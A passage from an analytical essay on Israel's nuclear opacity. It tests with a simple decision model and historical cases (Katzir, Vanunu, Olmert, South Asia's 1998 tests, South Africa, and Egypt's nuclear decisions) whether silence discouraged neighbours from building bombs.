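| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8, does not build | 4, does not build | None |

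Swapping H and F in the last two rows would not change either result. When B is 12, the neighbour's own security is enough reason for it to want a bomb. When B is 3, neither humiliation nor fear is enough to make a bomb worthwhile.

The neighbour builds a bomb if B is greater than C − H when the arsenal is declared, or greater than C − F when it is undeclared. If H is larger than F, silence therefore prevents a bomb whenever B is above C − H but no higher than C − F. If F is larger, silence causes a bomb whenever B is above C − F but no higher than C − H. With the numbers in the table, both ranges run from just above 5 up to 9. The range is as wide as the difference between H and F, so silence has no effect when the two are equal, even if both are large.

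Evron thinks that H was larger than F and that Egypt, at least, was close enough to a decision for the difference to matter. Anyone who blames silence for making the neighbours more afraid must think that F was larger. Silence could also have changed little, either because H and F were similar or because the neighbours' security needs were well outside the range. Which governments were inside that range depends on their individual histories.

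Maoz objects mainly to the arsenal, which affects B itself. Suppose a neighbour's B would be 3 if Israel had no nuclear weapons, but is 12 because Israel has them. The arsenal then causes the neighbour to build a bomb, and Israel's silence about its own weapons makes no difference.

The size of F depends on what Israel would have said instead. A bare admission would have relieved little of the fear that silence caused, so F would be small. If Israel had published the size of its arsenal and its rules for using it, F could be much larger. H must count only the humiliation that an announcement would add to what the neighbour already feels. Feldman reported that Egyptians already found the undeclared arsenal humiliating, which suggests that an announcement would have added less humiliation than it would have if they had known nothing about the arsenal.

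An announcement could also change C. If it weakened the NPT, an Arab government might expect a milder punishment for leaving the treaty, and C might fall from 10 to 8. With H at 5 and F at 1, silence would then prevent a bomb whenever B was above 3 but no higher than 9. The United States might instead respond by offering Arab states protection that they would lose if they built a bomb. If that raised C to 15, a neighbour facing a declared arsenal would build only if B was above 10. A declaration would then deter a neighbour with a B of 9.5, which would have built a bomb if Israel had stayed silent, even though that neighbour would find the declaration humiliating.

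## What happened when nuclear silence slipped or ended

A president, a technician, a prime minister and a junior minister have each said more about Israel's arsenal than the policy of opacity allowed, and India and Pakistan openly declared their own weapons in 1998. If acknowledgement is what forces rivals to arm, they should have reacted much more mildly to slips that a government could still deny than to open declarations.

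### President Katzir, 1974

In December 1974 Israel's president, the biophysicist Ephraim Katzir, held a reception for foreign science writers. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Katzir*, he reportedly told them that Israel had a nuclear potential and would use it under certain circumstances. When one writer asked which circumstances, he smiled and asked whether they expected him to name the date. He allegedly replied "Let the world worry" when another asked whether this potential worried Israelis.

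Katzir issued a clarification the next evening. He said Israel had the general scientific and technical ability to realise a nuclear potential if it wanted to, and he repeated the non-introduction formula. This changed his remark from one about a weapon to one about know-how that the leaders of many industrial countries could have made. In September 1975 Yitzhak Rabin, by then prime minister, called Israel "a non-nuclear country", according to Slovaronline's *Atomic Research and Development*.

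The strongest Egyptian statements of the period came before Katzir spoke. In June 1974 Anwar Sadat, who at other times dismissed talk of Israeli bombs, said he had intelligence reports that Israel had developed tactical atomic weapons. JTA's *Israel Does Not Have Tactical Atomic Weapons, Says Peres* (1974) records the denial by Shimon Peres, then defence minister. Around the same time Egypt's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, warned that Egypt would make nuclear weapons under certain circumstances. In JTA's *Kissinger Says Egypt Would Make Nuclear Weapons if Israel Does*, Henry Kissinger took him to mean that Egypt would do so if Israel did.

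Sadat was calmer in the weeks after Katzir's remarks. NZPA-Reuter's *Sadat rules out war as crisis solution* reports a television interview from January 1975 in which he said he was certain the Israelis had been preparing an atomic weapon. He based this on their French reactor and did not cite Katzir. He said Egypt would "answer back" if Israel used such a weapon, but that he was not preparing an attack and wanted a political settlement.

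The UN General Assembly approved the Egyptian and Iranian proposal for a nuclear-free zone only days after the reception, but Iran had been promoting the idea for some time. The governments of the region then sent the Secretary-General their views, which appear in the United Nations' *Establishment of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Region of the Middle East* (1975). Egypt wrote that it had no choice but to delay ratifying the NPT because Israel refused to join. Kuwait took the same position, and Qatar wrote that Arab states that had not yet joined were tending to wait for Israel. None of them mentioned Katzir. In October 1975 Fahmy added that the "oft-repeated" non-introduction formula changed nothing, and that the situation would change only if Israel joined the NPT, accepted inspections at Dimona and stopped seeking nuclear-capable weapons.

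### Mordechai Vanunu, 1986

Vanunu revealed far more than Katzir had. The Sunday Times published his account on 5 October 1986. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) described a factory beneath the Negev desert that had produced warheads for twenty years and had almost certainly begun making thermonuclear weapons. The estimate of 100 to 200 weapons startled specialists, but most Israelis already believed their country had a bomb. *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (MERIP, 1986) cites a poll from ten years earlier in which 62 per cent were convinced that it did and only 4 per cent believed it did not. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that the Sunday Times report, unlike earlier ones, had an identifiable source.

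Peres, now prime minister, repeated the non-introduction formula to his cabinet on the day of publication. The Foreign Ministry issued the same wording, and none of the ministers commented, according to JTA's *Peres* (1986). Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reports that a month later, as foreign minister, he went further and denied that Israel had produced any nuclear weapons. He said Vanunu's information was untrue but that the state should still prosecute him for discussing such matters.

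By then Israeli agents had kidnapped Vanunu in Italy. A closed court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison, eleven of which he spent in solitary confinement, according to Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower*. Governments do not usually kidnap and imprison someone over an invented story, so the trial came close to confirming what Peres had denied. Still, no Israeli official had said the weapons existed.

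Arab governments reacted quickly, if not very forcefully. On 10 October the Omani ambassador to the United Nations, writing for the Arab states, asked the General Assembly to discuss the disclosures. Al-Ansi (1986), in *Israeli nuclear armament*, called the matter important and urgent. Before the end of the month, twenty states had submitted a draft resolution. Egypt, which the Arab League had suspended after its peace treaty with Israel, is not on the United Nations list of sponsors. The draft condemned Israel for refusing to renounce nuclear weapons and urged other countries to end nuclear cooperation with it. But Arab delegates introduced a similar draft almost every year, according to JTA's *Arab Group in the UN Condemns Israel for Its Production of Nuclear Weapons*.

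Israel's delegate, Shalheveth Freier, replied that it was unreasonable to take political action based on unconfirmed news reports. Freier had run Israel's Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s and presumably knew how accurate the reports were. He could still give that answer because his government had admitted nothing.

The disclosures seem to have had more effect at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its General Conference defeated a resolution on the "Israeli nuclear threat" in 1986, but in 1987 it adopted an amended version that referred to "recent information" about Israel's possession of nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *IAEA resolution on the “Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat” is adopted for the first time* notes that Iraq and Syria cited Vanunu in their supporting papers. Iran and Iraq, then at war, both sponsored the resolution.

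Cohen calls the official Arab response muted, but that describes what these governments did better than how much they said. None is known to have started a weapons programme because of Vanunu's disclosures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Iraq already had a secret programme and its scientists could have worked faster without outsiders noticing.

### Ehud Olmert, 2006

On 11 December 2006 a German television channel broadcast an interview in which Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, objected to comparing Israel with Iran, which had threatened to wipe Israel off the map. He asked whether the two were on the same level when the Iranians were "aspiring to have nuclear weapons, as France, America, Russia and Israel". A week earlier Israeli officials had criticised Robert Gates, the incoming American defence secretary, for a similar slip.

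Olmert's spokeswoman denied that he had admitted anything. According to The Independent, his office said he had been listing responsible countries, not nuclear-armed ones, though some analysts suspected he had meant to warn Iran. The next day, standing beside the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, he repeated the non-introduction formula and said there was "no need to explain it any further". DW's *German-Israeli Talks* (2006) reports that Knesset members from several parties called on him to resign.

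*Mounting Calls For UN Action Over Israeli Nuclear Arms* (Zayan, 2006) collected reactions from the region. Iran's foreign ministry called the remark a "confession" and asked the Security Council to act. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, wanted the United States to support sanctions against Israel. Mohammed Sobeih of the Arab League demanded that Israel open its nuclear sites, but also said that "everyone knows" it has weapons of mass destruction. The closest example of the domestic pressure that Evron describes came from Egypt's Muslim Brothers, who held about a fifth of the seats in parliament. They demanded an urgent session with the prime minister present and called the arsenal a danger to national security.

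RFE/RL's *Arab Gulf States Say They Want Nuclear Technology* (2006) reports that the Gulf monarchies also announced a study of a joint nuclear energy programme on 10 December. By that date, it could not have been a response to Olmert, whose remarks were broadcast the next day.

In February 2007 the Arab states sent the United Nations a joint letter about Israeli Prime Minister Olmert's declaration about Israel's nuclear weapons. In the United Nations' *Israeli nuclear capabilities* (2007), they wrote that the declaration "comes as no surprise" but was significant because no Israeli of such high rank had made one before. They called it a new confirmation of their suspicions, but asked only for action by the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, as they had for years.

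Their position then hardened somewhat. An Arab summit in March 2007 decided that Arab nuclear policy needed "comprehensive revision", according to the League of Arab States. A year later the League announced that its members would leave the NPT if Israel ever officially acknowledged its weapons. According to a report by the French news agency AFP, published in Daily News Egypt as *Arab League will call for leaving nuclear treaty if Israel admits to atomic weapons*, the Arab states would first ask the Security Council to make Israel destroy the arsenal and accept inspections, and would leave only if that failed. Evron, relying on *Haaretz*, dates the decision to the summit of March 2009, but AFP reported it before the Damascus summit of March 2008.

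The threat makes sense only if the Arab League did not regard Olmert's words as an official acknowledgement. By accepting that Israel's silence had not ended, Arab governments avoided having to carry it out. Both sides could benefit from the pretence, much as Carson argues rival governments did in the Korean War.

### Amichai Eliyahu, 2023

On 5 November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, a radio interviewer asked Amichai Eliyahu, Israel's heritage minister, whether Israel should drop an atomic bomb there. Eliyahu, a member of a far-right party, answered that this was one option. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the remark disconnected from reality and suspended him from cabinet meetings, but did not dismiss him. Eliyahu then said that anyone with sense would have understood the remark as metaphorical. Netanyahu's rebuke addressed how Israel was fighting the war but not whether it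 had nuclear weapons.

Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates condemned Eliyahu, and the Saudi foreign ministry complained that Israel had not removed him from office. The Arab League's secretary-general, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, took his words as confirmation that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Iran's foreign minister called for urgent action by the Security Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency. No Arab state left the NPT. It is hard to say how much of the anger concerned the arsenal, because Eliyahu had just talked about using it on more than two million people during a war that these governments already opposed.

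Eliyahu's remark was deniable because he had no role in nuclear policy. Katzir was a ceremonial president, Vanunu was a technician whom the government called a liar, and Olmert withdrew his words within a day. These episodes show that Arab states and Iran could tolerate leaks, but not how they would have responded if an Israeli prime minister had deliberately announced the arsenal and stood by the announcement.

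People who think silence changed little have another explanation for the mild reactions, which is that Katzir, Olmert and Eliyahu told other governments almost nothing new. Nasser had threatened Israel when the Dimona reactor became public in 1960, but the reactor was news then. On this view, a formal announcement would also have produced little more than letters to the United Nations. Vanunu's case is harder to explain this way because he did provide new information.

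### India and Pakistan before 1998

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Indira Gandhi's government could not hide the test, but it left the purpose open to dispute by calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denying that it was building weapons.

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said his country would not give in to nuclear blackmail, but he had decided to seek a bomb more than two years earlier. In January 1972, weeks after Pakistan had lost a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh, he gathered the country's leading scientists in the city of Multan. The Indian test made the work more urgent. Later in 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had learned about uranium centrifuges in the Netherlands, offered Bhutto his help. Pakistan thus resembles the neighbour in the earlier calculation whose security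 needs are reason enough to build, since defeat had given it a motive before India's test.

For more than two decades neither India nor Pakistan officially admitted to having nuclear weapons, though prominent Pakistanis said several times that their country had them or could build them. In 1987 A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb, and later disowned the interview. The same year, President Zia ul-Haq told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build one whenever it wished. An American law, the Pressler amendment, allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush refused to certify this. In 1994 Nawaz Sharif, then in opposition, told a rally that Pakistan possessed an atomic bomb, and the government denied it.

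India did not answer any of these disclosures with a test. It came close in 1995, when American officials saw preparations in satellite images and Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao held back. But Indian leaders were mainly worried then that the indefinite extension of the NPT and the negotiations for a worldwide test ban might close off their chance to test. Leaks from a rival were apparently tolerable in South Asia too, at least for a larger country that could already build its own bomb.

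### The tests of May 1998

The Bharatiya Janata Party came to power in India in March 1998 after promising to equip the country with nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and declared India a nuclear weapon state. Sharif, prime minister of Pakistan again, now had to choose publicly whether to match India.

Benazir Bhutto, the opposition leader, demanded a nuclear test and taunted Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif at a rally by throwing down her bangles, implying that he was not man enough to order one. Religious parties and much of the press also wanted a test. On 18 May India's home minister, L. K. Advani, warned Pakistan that the strategic situation had changed and that it should give up its policy on Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. After that, Pakistanis who wanted a test could argue that restraint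 was dangerous as well as humiliating.

President Clinton telephoned Sharif repeatedly to ask him not to test. American officials offered to seek repeal of the Pressler amendment, resolve a dispute over F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for but never received, and provide economic and military aid. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, went to Islamabad to make the case in person. According to Talbott, Sharif asked how he could take American advice if he was out of office.

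The offers had weaknesses. Some needed congressional approval, and the undelivered aircraft gave Pakistanis reason to doubt American promises. Washington was also not offering to defend Pakistan against India. Meanwhile, at their Birmingham summit, G8 leaders condemned the Indian tests but could not agree on joint sanctions, which made it seem that India might face only light penalties.

Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May, seventeen days after India began its own round, and another on 30 May. Foreign seismologists doubted the number. The announced total of six equalled India's, counting India's 1974 explosion, and Sharif told Pakistanis that they had settled the score. His government froze foreign-currency bank accounts as it prepared for sanctions that the economy could barely withstand.

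Pakistan's response to India's May 1998 nuclear tests is the best evidence that states feel pressure to respond when a rival declares its nuclear capability. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had known for years that India could build nuclear weapons, and Pakistan had tolerated that capability while it was undeclared. After India's tests, Sharif was offered large rewards for not testing and could expect heavy penalties if he did, but he tested within three weeks.

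Sharif had motives besides domestic politics. Pakistani officers and scientists wanted proof that their devices worked, and Advani's warning gave them a military reason to demonstrate this. Because India had tested its weapons as well as declaring them, the case cannot show how Sharif would have responded to a declaration alone.

Pakistan's response was also unusually easy because it already had nuclear devices and had prepared test tunnels years before. Sharif had to decide whether to reveal a weapon, while an Egyptian president facing an Israeli announcement in 1970 would have had to build one from very little. The events of May 1998 are therefore evidence of pressure to test, but little evidence of whether a declared weapon makes a country without one start a programme.

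The closest Middle Eastern parallel would therefore be an Iranian bomb, which could put Israel in Sharif's position. Cohen wrote in 2008 that, according to Israeli conventional wisdom, an Iranian test would almost certainly require Israel to test too. He thought the choice would be less clear if Iran acquired a bomb without acknowledging it. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, Israel showed no wish to join them. Netanyahu's office repeated the non-introduction formula and directed attention to Iran, as Slovaronline recounts.

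### South Africa's late disclosure

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, starting in the late 1970s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled after he took office in 1989, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. De Klerk disclosed the program to parliament only in March 1993, when South Africa no longer had an arsenal for other states to match.

Outsiders had suspected the programme long before. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the South African government abandoned the site under pressure from the United States and other powers. The government later planned to stay silent unless the country faced a grave military threat. It would then tell Western governments privately about the weapons and, if they still did not help, announce or test one. The planners expected an admission to change how foreign governments behaved, but they had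 the United States in mind more than neighbouring African states.

None of those neighbours tried to build a bomb during the years of suspicion or after the disclosure. Angola, Mozambique and Zimbabwe had neither the money nor the industry to build one, so their restraint is not evidence that South Africa's silence calmed them.

De Klerk's announcement met with relief, and international inspectors were able to check that the weapons were gone. Because South Africa had already given up its weapons, acknowledging them posed no challenge that another government had to answer. The case supports Nabil Fahmy's view that Israel should disclose its arsenal as part of giving it up, but it does not show what would happen if Israel announced its weapons and kept them.

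## Why Egypt did not build a bomb

Yair Evron thinks Egypt matters more than any other Arab state in judging opacity. It was the most powerful of Israel's neighbours, fought Israel in 1956, 1967 and 1973, and had a nuclear programme before Dimona became public, yet it never built a bomb. Few Egyptian government papers on the subject are available, so historians rely on interviews and on American and British archives. *Bombs Unbuilt* (Walsh 2001), an MIT doctoral thesis, used such sources to trace 54 Egyptian nuclear decisions and outcomes. Many of the people Walsh interviewed were recalling events from thirty years before, and some had reputations to protect.

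### Nasser's response to Dimona

Egypt founded its Atomic Energy Establishment in 1955, mainly for research, medicine and electricity. Ibrahim Hilmy Abdel Rahman, who organised it, asked the two security officers on its council whether he should prepare for weapons. Their superiors told him to concentrate on peaceful uses for now, but to keep a military option open. The Soviet Union then supplied a research reactor too small to produce useful amounts of plutonium.

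Egyptian intelligence apparently knew about Dimona before the public did. Amin Howeidy, a senior intelligence officer who later became defence minister, told Walsh that he had sent aircraft to photograph the site. He ended the flights in 1959, by which time he believed Israel had begun pursuing a bomb. That year an Egyptian physicist at an American laboratory also warned his government that Israelis were working in the laboratory's plutonium group. Neither the flights nor the warning seems to have made nuclear weapons a priority in Cairo.

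Nasser reacted strongly only after David Ben-Gurion publicly admitted, on 21 December 1960, that Israel was building a reactor. Two days later Nasser said an Israeli bomb would mean the beginning of a war, and Egypt would get a bomb too, "at any price". In January 1961 Egypt proposed that the Arab League match Israel with a joint nuclear programme, which Egypt would host and the other members would help pay for, but the Arab monarchies showed little enthusiasm. Nasser also put Salah Hedayat, a former ordnance officer who ran the Atomic Energy Establishment, in charge of a new science ministry. Hedayat hoped to match Israel's nuclear capability.

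This sequence is some of the best evidence from Egypt for Evron's argument. Officials who knew about Dimona did little while it was secret, and Nasser acted once it became public. However, photographs of a building site may not have convinced him, and the American government's findings, which reached the newspapers that December, may have removed his doubts. Ben-Gurion also admitted only to a reactor, which he called peaceful, so the episode doesn't show how Egypt would have responded to a declared weapon.

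An American envoy, John McCloy, later saw signs of the same political pressure. President Kennedy sent him to Cairo in June 1963 to propose that Egypt give up missiles and military nuclear work. Israel would promise not to develop nuclear weapons in return for an American security guarantee. Nasser was polite but cool. McCloy reported that Nasser was worried mainly about political feeling in Egypt and other Arab countries, and less about military considerations. Hermann Eilts, an American diplomat who attended one of the meetings, thought McCloy was too pessimistic about Nasser's answer.

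In April 1963 Nasser told Robert Komer, a White House official, that Egypt had built two biological weapons laboratories because it knew of one in Israel. He implied that Egypt was moving towards military uses of nuclear energy for the same reason. If he was telling the truth, Egypt started some smaller projects because it believed Israel had similar ones, without needing an Israeli admission.

### How serious the effort was

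Egypt's most important nuclear project was a large power reactor. Egypt preferred one that ran on natural uranium, which it hoped to mine itself. With a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, such a reactor would also have offered the most direct route to a bomb. West German experts came to Cairo in January 1961 and later sent a proposal, but in July their government was still waiting for a reply. Egypt did not invite bids until September 1964.

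Siemens offered a natural-uranium reactor and a plant to make its fuel. Westinghouse offered a light-water reactor, which experts considered less suitable for producing plutonium. Egypt chose Westinghouse. All the Egyptian atomic energy officials Walsh interviewed said Westinghouse had made the best financial offer. A government determined to build a bomb would probably have preferred Siemens.

There are other accounts of why Egypt did not buy the German reactor. *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory, 1995) says the two sides had reportedly reached a deal, but it collapsed when Egypt broke off relations with West Germany over the sale of tanks to Israel. Walsh found that they were still negotiating almost a month after West Germany recognised Israel in March 1965. Evron thought Egypt failed to get a natural-uranium reactor because the suppliers insisted on controlling the plutonium. If so, Egypt's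 reluctance to accept that condition suggests it wanted to keep a weapons option.

Hedayat had meanwhile lost most of his influence. A group of scientists who resented his military style and lack of an advanced degree took the unusual step of complaining to his superiors in writing. He had also quarrelled with Ali Sabri, a powerful minister. He lost the science ministry in 1964 and the Atomic Energy Establishment a year later, when his chief rival there replaced him. Egypt's main advocate of matching Israel was therefore out of office before Israel had a nuclear weapon.

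The armed forces had their own "special projects" group, which worked mainly on rockets. It probably also explored radiological weapons, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and may have sought nuclear weapons technology. Egypt seems to have lost interest in the radiological work by late 1963. It put much more effort into missiles. Gregory describes a crash programme that produced about a hundred rockets with German help, although none entered service. He finds that Nasser never considered a similar programme for a bomb. Walsh likewise found no nuclear effort comparable to the American wartime bomb project, or even to Egypt's own High Dam at Aswan.

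Poverty alone does not easily explain Egypt's restraint. The economy grew quickly until about 1965, and Nasser had some money for a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s. He spent it on other things, including missiles and the civil war in Yemen, where he sent as much as a third of his army.

### Requests to foreign suppliers

Nasser also looked abroad for a quicker route. Before 1962 Egypt asked India for help, most likely with reprocessing. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru advised Nasser to go slowly because of the region's wars, and said India could not pass on sensitive technology because it depended on Canadian assistance.

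Mohamed Hassanein Heikal, a journalist and confidant of Nasser, told Walsh about two further conversations. In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked Nasser whether he wanted a Soviet reactor to make weapons. According to Heikal, Nasser replied that he wanted nuclear technology but not bombs, and that Israel would use a bomb only if Egypt attacked it. In December 1963, however, Nasser asked the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, about nuclear weapons technology. Zhou answered that no country would share its nuclear weapons. After China's first test the following year, Egyptian officials went there to seek a reprocessing laboratory, and China promised to help but did little.

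Gregory cites reports that Egypt asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and China in 1967, and that both refused. Walsh distrusts some of the reports about the Soviet Union, but five sources, including a former Egyptian ambassador to Moscow, told him that Nasser had talked with the Soviets about acquiring nuclear weapons or the technology for them.

These refusals closed off the easiest ways to get a bomb. Gregory says suppliers frustrated Egypt's attempts to obtain weapons technology in the 1960s and 1970s. But she blames the nuclear programme's slow overall progress more on weak political support, lack of money and, later, environmental worries. Walsh adds that suppliers withheld only weapons and the most sensitive equipment, and were eager to sell almost everything else. Egypt could have used what they sold to train scientists and work towards a bomb over ten or fifteen years,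 as India did.

Gregory contrasts Nasser with Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who sought money for a bomb from the oil-rich Arab states. The comparison is a little unfair, because Egypt had asked the Arab League to pay for a joint programme. Nasser's secretary, Sami Sharaf, said Egypt asked repeatedly.

### Defeat in 1967 and signature of the NPT

Nasser sounded most threatening shortly before the Six-Day War. In 1966 he warned several times that Egypt would not stand by while Israel built a bomb, and in May he told the BBC that Egypt was thinking of developing its own. James Harden emphasized Egypt's unused plan to strike Dimona, but Hassan Elbahtimy, who studied the Egyptian side of the 1967 crisis, found that Dimona played only a marginal role in Egypt's path to war. If Elbahtimy is right, Nasser risked war for other reasons, and his threats over an Israeli bomb and his promise to get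 a bomb at any price are poor guides to how he would have responded to one.

Egypt lost its oil wells in Sinai and its income from the Suez Canal in the 1967 war. The government froze the Atomic Energy Establishment's funding, cancelled its building projects and shelved the Westinghouse reactor. Hasan al-Badri, a general who advised Nasser at the time, recalled that Nasser's war council often discussed nuclear weapons. According to al-Badri, Nasser decided that Egypt could have a bomb only "if the national budget is cut in half", and he was unwilling to impose that on Egyptians. Heikal and another writer say that Egyptian officials went to China soon after the war to buy weapons technology, but one of the three men who made the trip denied discussing weapons.

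Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but would not ratify it until Israel joined. Egypt gave up little by signing, because it did not yet have to accept the treaty's inspections and could not have afforded a bomb anyway.

### What Egyptian leaders believed about Israel's bomb

Walsh concludes that Egyptian leaders were unsure whether Israel had nuclear weapons when the 1967 war began, but that by 1973 they believed it did and accounted for Israel's weapons in their military planning. Emily Landau, who wrote a study of Arab perceptions of Israel's nuclear posture with Ariel Levite, similarly suggests in INSS's *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma* that Egypt concluded in the early 1970s that Israel had most likely crossed the nuclear threshold.

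During his 1977 visit to Jerusalem, Sadat supposedly told Yigael Yadin, Israel's deputy prime minister, that Israel's nuclear weapons had kept Egyptian forces from advancing further into Sinai in 1973. This often-repeated story comes from the Israeli side, and Sadat had reasons to flatter his hosts and to excuse his army's limited advance. It fits other evidence that Egypt believed by 1973 that Israel had the bomb, but it is weak evidence that the bomb decided Egypt's war aims. Walsh argues instead that Sadat wanted a limited war to make the superpowers deal with the dispute.

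Egypt therefore worked hardest on nuclear weapons when it feared a bomb that Israel was still developing, and lost interest as its leaders became sure that Israel had one. If governments responded only to what they believed about a rival's weapons, Egypt would have tried harder after 1970. Evron could reply that Egypt's leaders reached this conclusion privately and that Israel never made it a public challenge. But Egypt was also at its poorest in the years when it became certain, and Nasser died in 1970 and Sadat, who had different priorities, replaced him.

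### Sadat's decision to ratify

Sadat was more interested in nuclear power than in nuclear weapons. Several countries, including the United States, offered him reactors after the 1973 war. In 1975 he initialled a preliminary agreement with the Americans for two large ones. He accepted strict inspections as part of the deal. In 1978 he placed the Atomic Energy Establishment under the Ministry of Electricity, which moved nuclear policy from the president to a civilian utility. Ahmed Fakhr, a retired general, said that Sadat never asked the armed forces to study a nuclear weapons option.

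During the negotiations that led to the 1979 peace treaty, Egyptian diplomats asked Israel to pledge that it would not use nuclear weapons against Egypt, and Israel refused. Opacity made such a pledge awkward, because promising not to use nuclear weapons would have hinted that Israel had them.

In February 1980 the United States declined to finance a reactor sale because Egypt had not ratified the NPT. Sadat appointed a commission under Boutros Boutros-Ghali, later UN Secretary-General, to reconsider the treaty. The commission examined whether Egypt could build nuclear weapons as well as whether it should. Officers opposed ratification and submitted a brief claiming that Israel had forty warheads. Many diplomats also objected because Israel had not joined. A minority wanted to ratify so that Egypt could buy technology that would help it match Israel, but most supporters of the treaty saw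 it as the end of Egypt's nuclear ambitions. Sadat announced that December that Egypt would ratify, and it did so in February 1981.

The officers' brief is a problem for defenders of opacity. Although Israel admitted nothing, Egyptian officers cited a number of warheads as fact in a confidential discussion. If Israel's silence helped Sadat, it did so by sparing him a public demand to match a declared arsenal.

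There is one hint that opacity helped more directly, by giving Egypt a diplomatic reason to ratify alone. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian ambassador whom Gregory quotes, said Egypt ratified because it wanted nuclear electricity and because in 1980 the UN General Assembly had for the first time adopted by consensus a resolution on a nuclear-free Middle East, with Israel taking part. Israel gave up nothing by joining the consensus, but it would have found joining much harder if it had just declared a nuclear arsenal. Shaker was speaking in 1995, however, when Egypt was campaigning for an Israeli signature and had reason to present its own as part of a regional bargain.

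Egypt gave up the right to build a bomb partly to get nuclear power stations. It soon signed agreements for reactors with France, the United States and West Germany, but it could not arrange the financing. It suspended the plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and cancelled the bidding a year later.

### The Defence Ministry's request in 1984

An unnamed source told Walsh that in 1984 the Defence Ministry asked President Hosni Mubarak for permission to start a nuclear weapons programme. Mubarak reportedly refused outright, saying that Egypt had made a commitment under the NPT, that discovery would damage its credibility, and that in a time of peace it should deal with Israel's arsenal by political means.

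The defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, may have pursued nuclear weapons work on a small scale. Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-American engineer convicted in the United States of smuggling missile technology, told investigators that an Egyptian colonel had obtained a little uranium in France and planned to buy more and have it enriched in Pakistan. Helmy later withdrew the claim, and Gregory calls a similar report unsubstantiated. Reports of such activity stop around 1989, when Abu Ghazala left office.

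Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures came in the middle of this period. According to Walsh, some members of Egypt's security elite had by then come to accept an Israeli "bomb in the basement" until a wider peace was possible. Vanunu's account suggested that some of the weapons might be for battlefield use, which was much harder to accept. The question of a response may have reached Egypt's cabinet, but if it did, the political leadership again rejected a bomb. Evron's argument predicts private alarm without a new weapons programme, but one would expect the same of a government that had joined the NPT and depended on American aid.

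### Institutions, norms and economic strategy

Walsh tested fifteen explanations of nuclear restraint against the records of Egypt and Australia, both of which sought a bomb and gave up. Israeli opacity was not one of the fifteen, so his results count against it only where another explanation is enough by itself to explain a country's restraint. Bureaucratic politics and the NPT explained restraint best, though his evidence for both is stronger for Australia than for Egypt.

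In Egypt, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and domestic politics together discouraged a bomb. The Ministry of Electricity wanted reactors and could get them only if Egypt ratified the treaty, while the agency that had once hoped to match Israel lost its independence. Ratification then strengthened opponents of a bomb. In the early 1980s, for example, senior officials told the Atomic Energy Establishment not to discuss buying a type of research reactor that other countries had used in weapons programmes. But the treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so it cannot explain Egypt's earlier restraint.

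Maria Rost Rublee, who also interviewed Egyptians, places more emphasis on international norms against nuclear weapons, together with domestic factors. Walsh's reply to such arguments is that no such norm existed in the first decades of the nuclear age and that the NPT later created it. It is hard to choose between them in Mubarak's case, because his worry about Egypt's credibility could reflect a norm, a legal commitment or simply the likely American reaction.

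The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders who seek growth through trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because a bomb would endanger both, while leaders of closed, state-run economies have less to lose. Egypt roughly fits this pattern. Nasser nationalised industry and looked for nuclear help abroad, while Sadat opened the economy to foreign investors and ratified the NPT. But Nasser never committed to building a bomb, even though his economy was closed. A related explanation, that liberalising governments join the NPT to attract investment, failed Walsh's tests.

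Egypt's alliances also affected whether a bomb was worth building. The New York Times reported in 1966 that Moscow had offered Egypt nuclear protection in place of weapons. Walsh is sceptical, but such an offer would have given Nasser a reason for restraint unrelated to Israeli silence. American pressure achieved little in the 1960s. Nasser assured President Johnson in 1964 that Egypt was not thinking of bringing nuclear weapons into the region, but he sought Chinese help the next year. Egypt had far more to lose after its 1979 peace treaty with Israel. INSS notes that Egypt has since been careful not to press the nuclear issue so far that it seriously endangers relations with Israel or the United States.

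### Chemical weapons as a substitute

Egypt had chemical weapons before Dimona and used them in Yemen in the 1960s, while it was still seeking a nuclear bomb, so it did not acquire them as a substitute for one. They could have become a substitute later, after Egypt gave up the nuclear option. Its refusal to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 is consistent with this.

In a television interview in October 1998, Mubarak said that Israel might attack Egypt with chemical or nuclear weapons, and that it made no sense for Egypt to have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons while Israel did as it liked. This shows that he thought about the overall balance across all three kinds of weapons, but not that he saw chemical weapons as a reason to do without a bomb. The Defence Ministry's request in 1984 suggests that Egyptian officers did not think chemical weapons were enough.

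If Egypt's chemical weapons were a substitute for a nuclear bomb, as Zeev Maoz's argument implies, Egypt's lack of a bomb would be poor evidence that Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons had kept Egypt calm.

### How much opacity can claim

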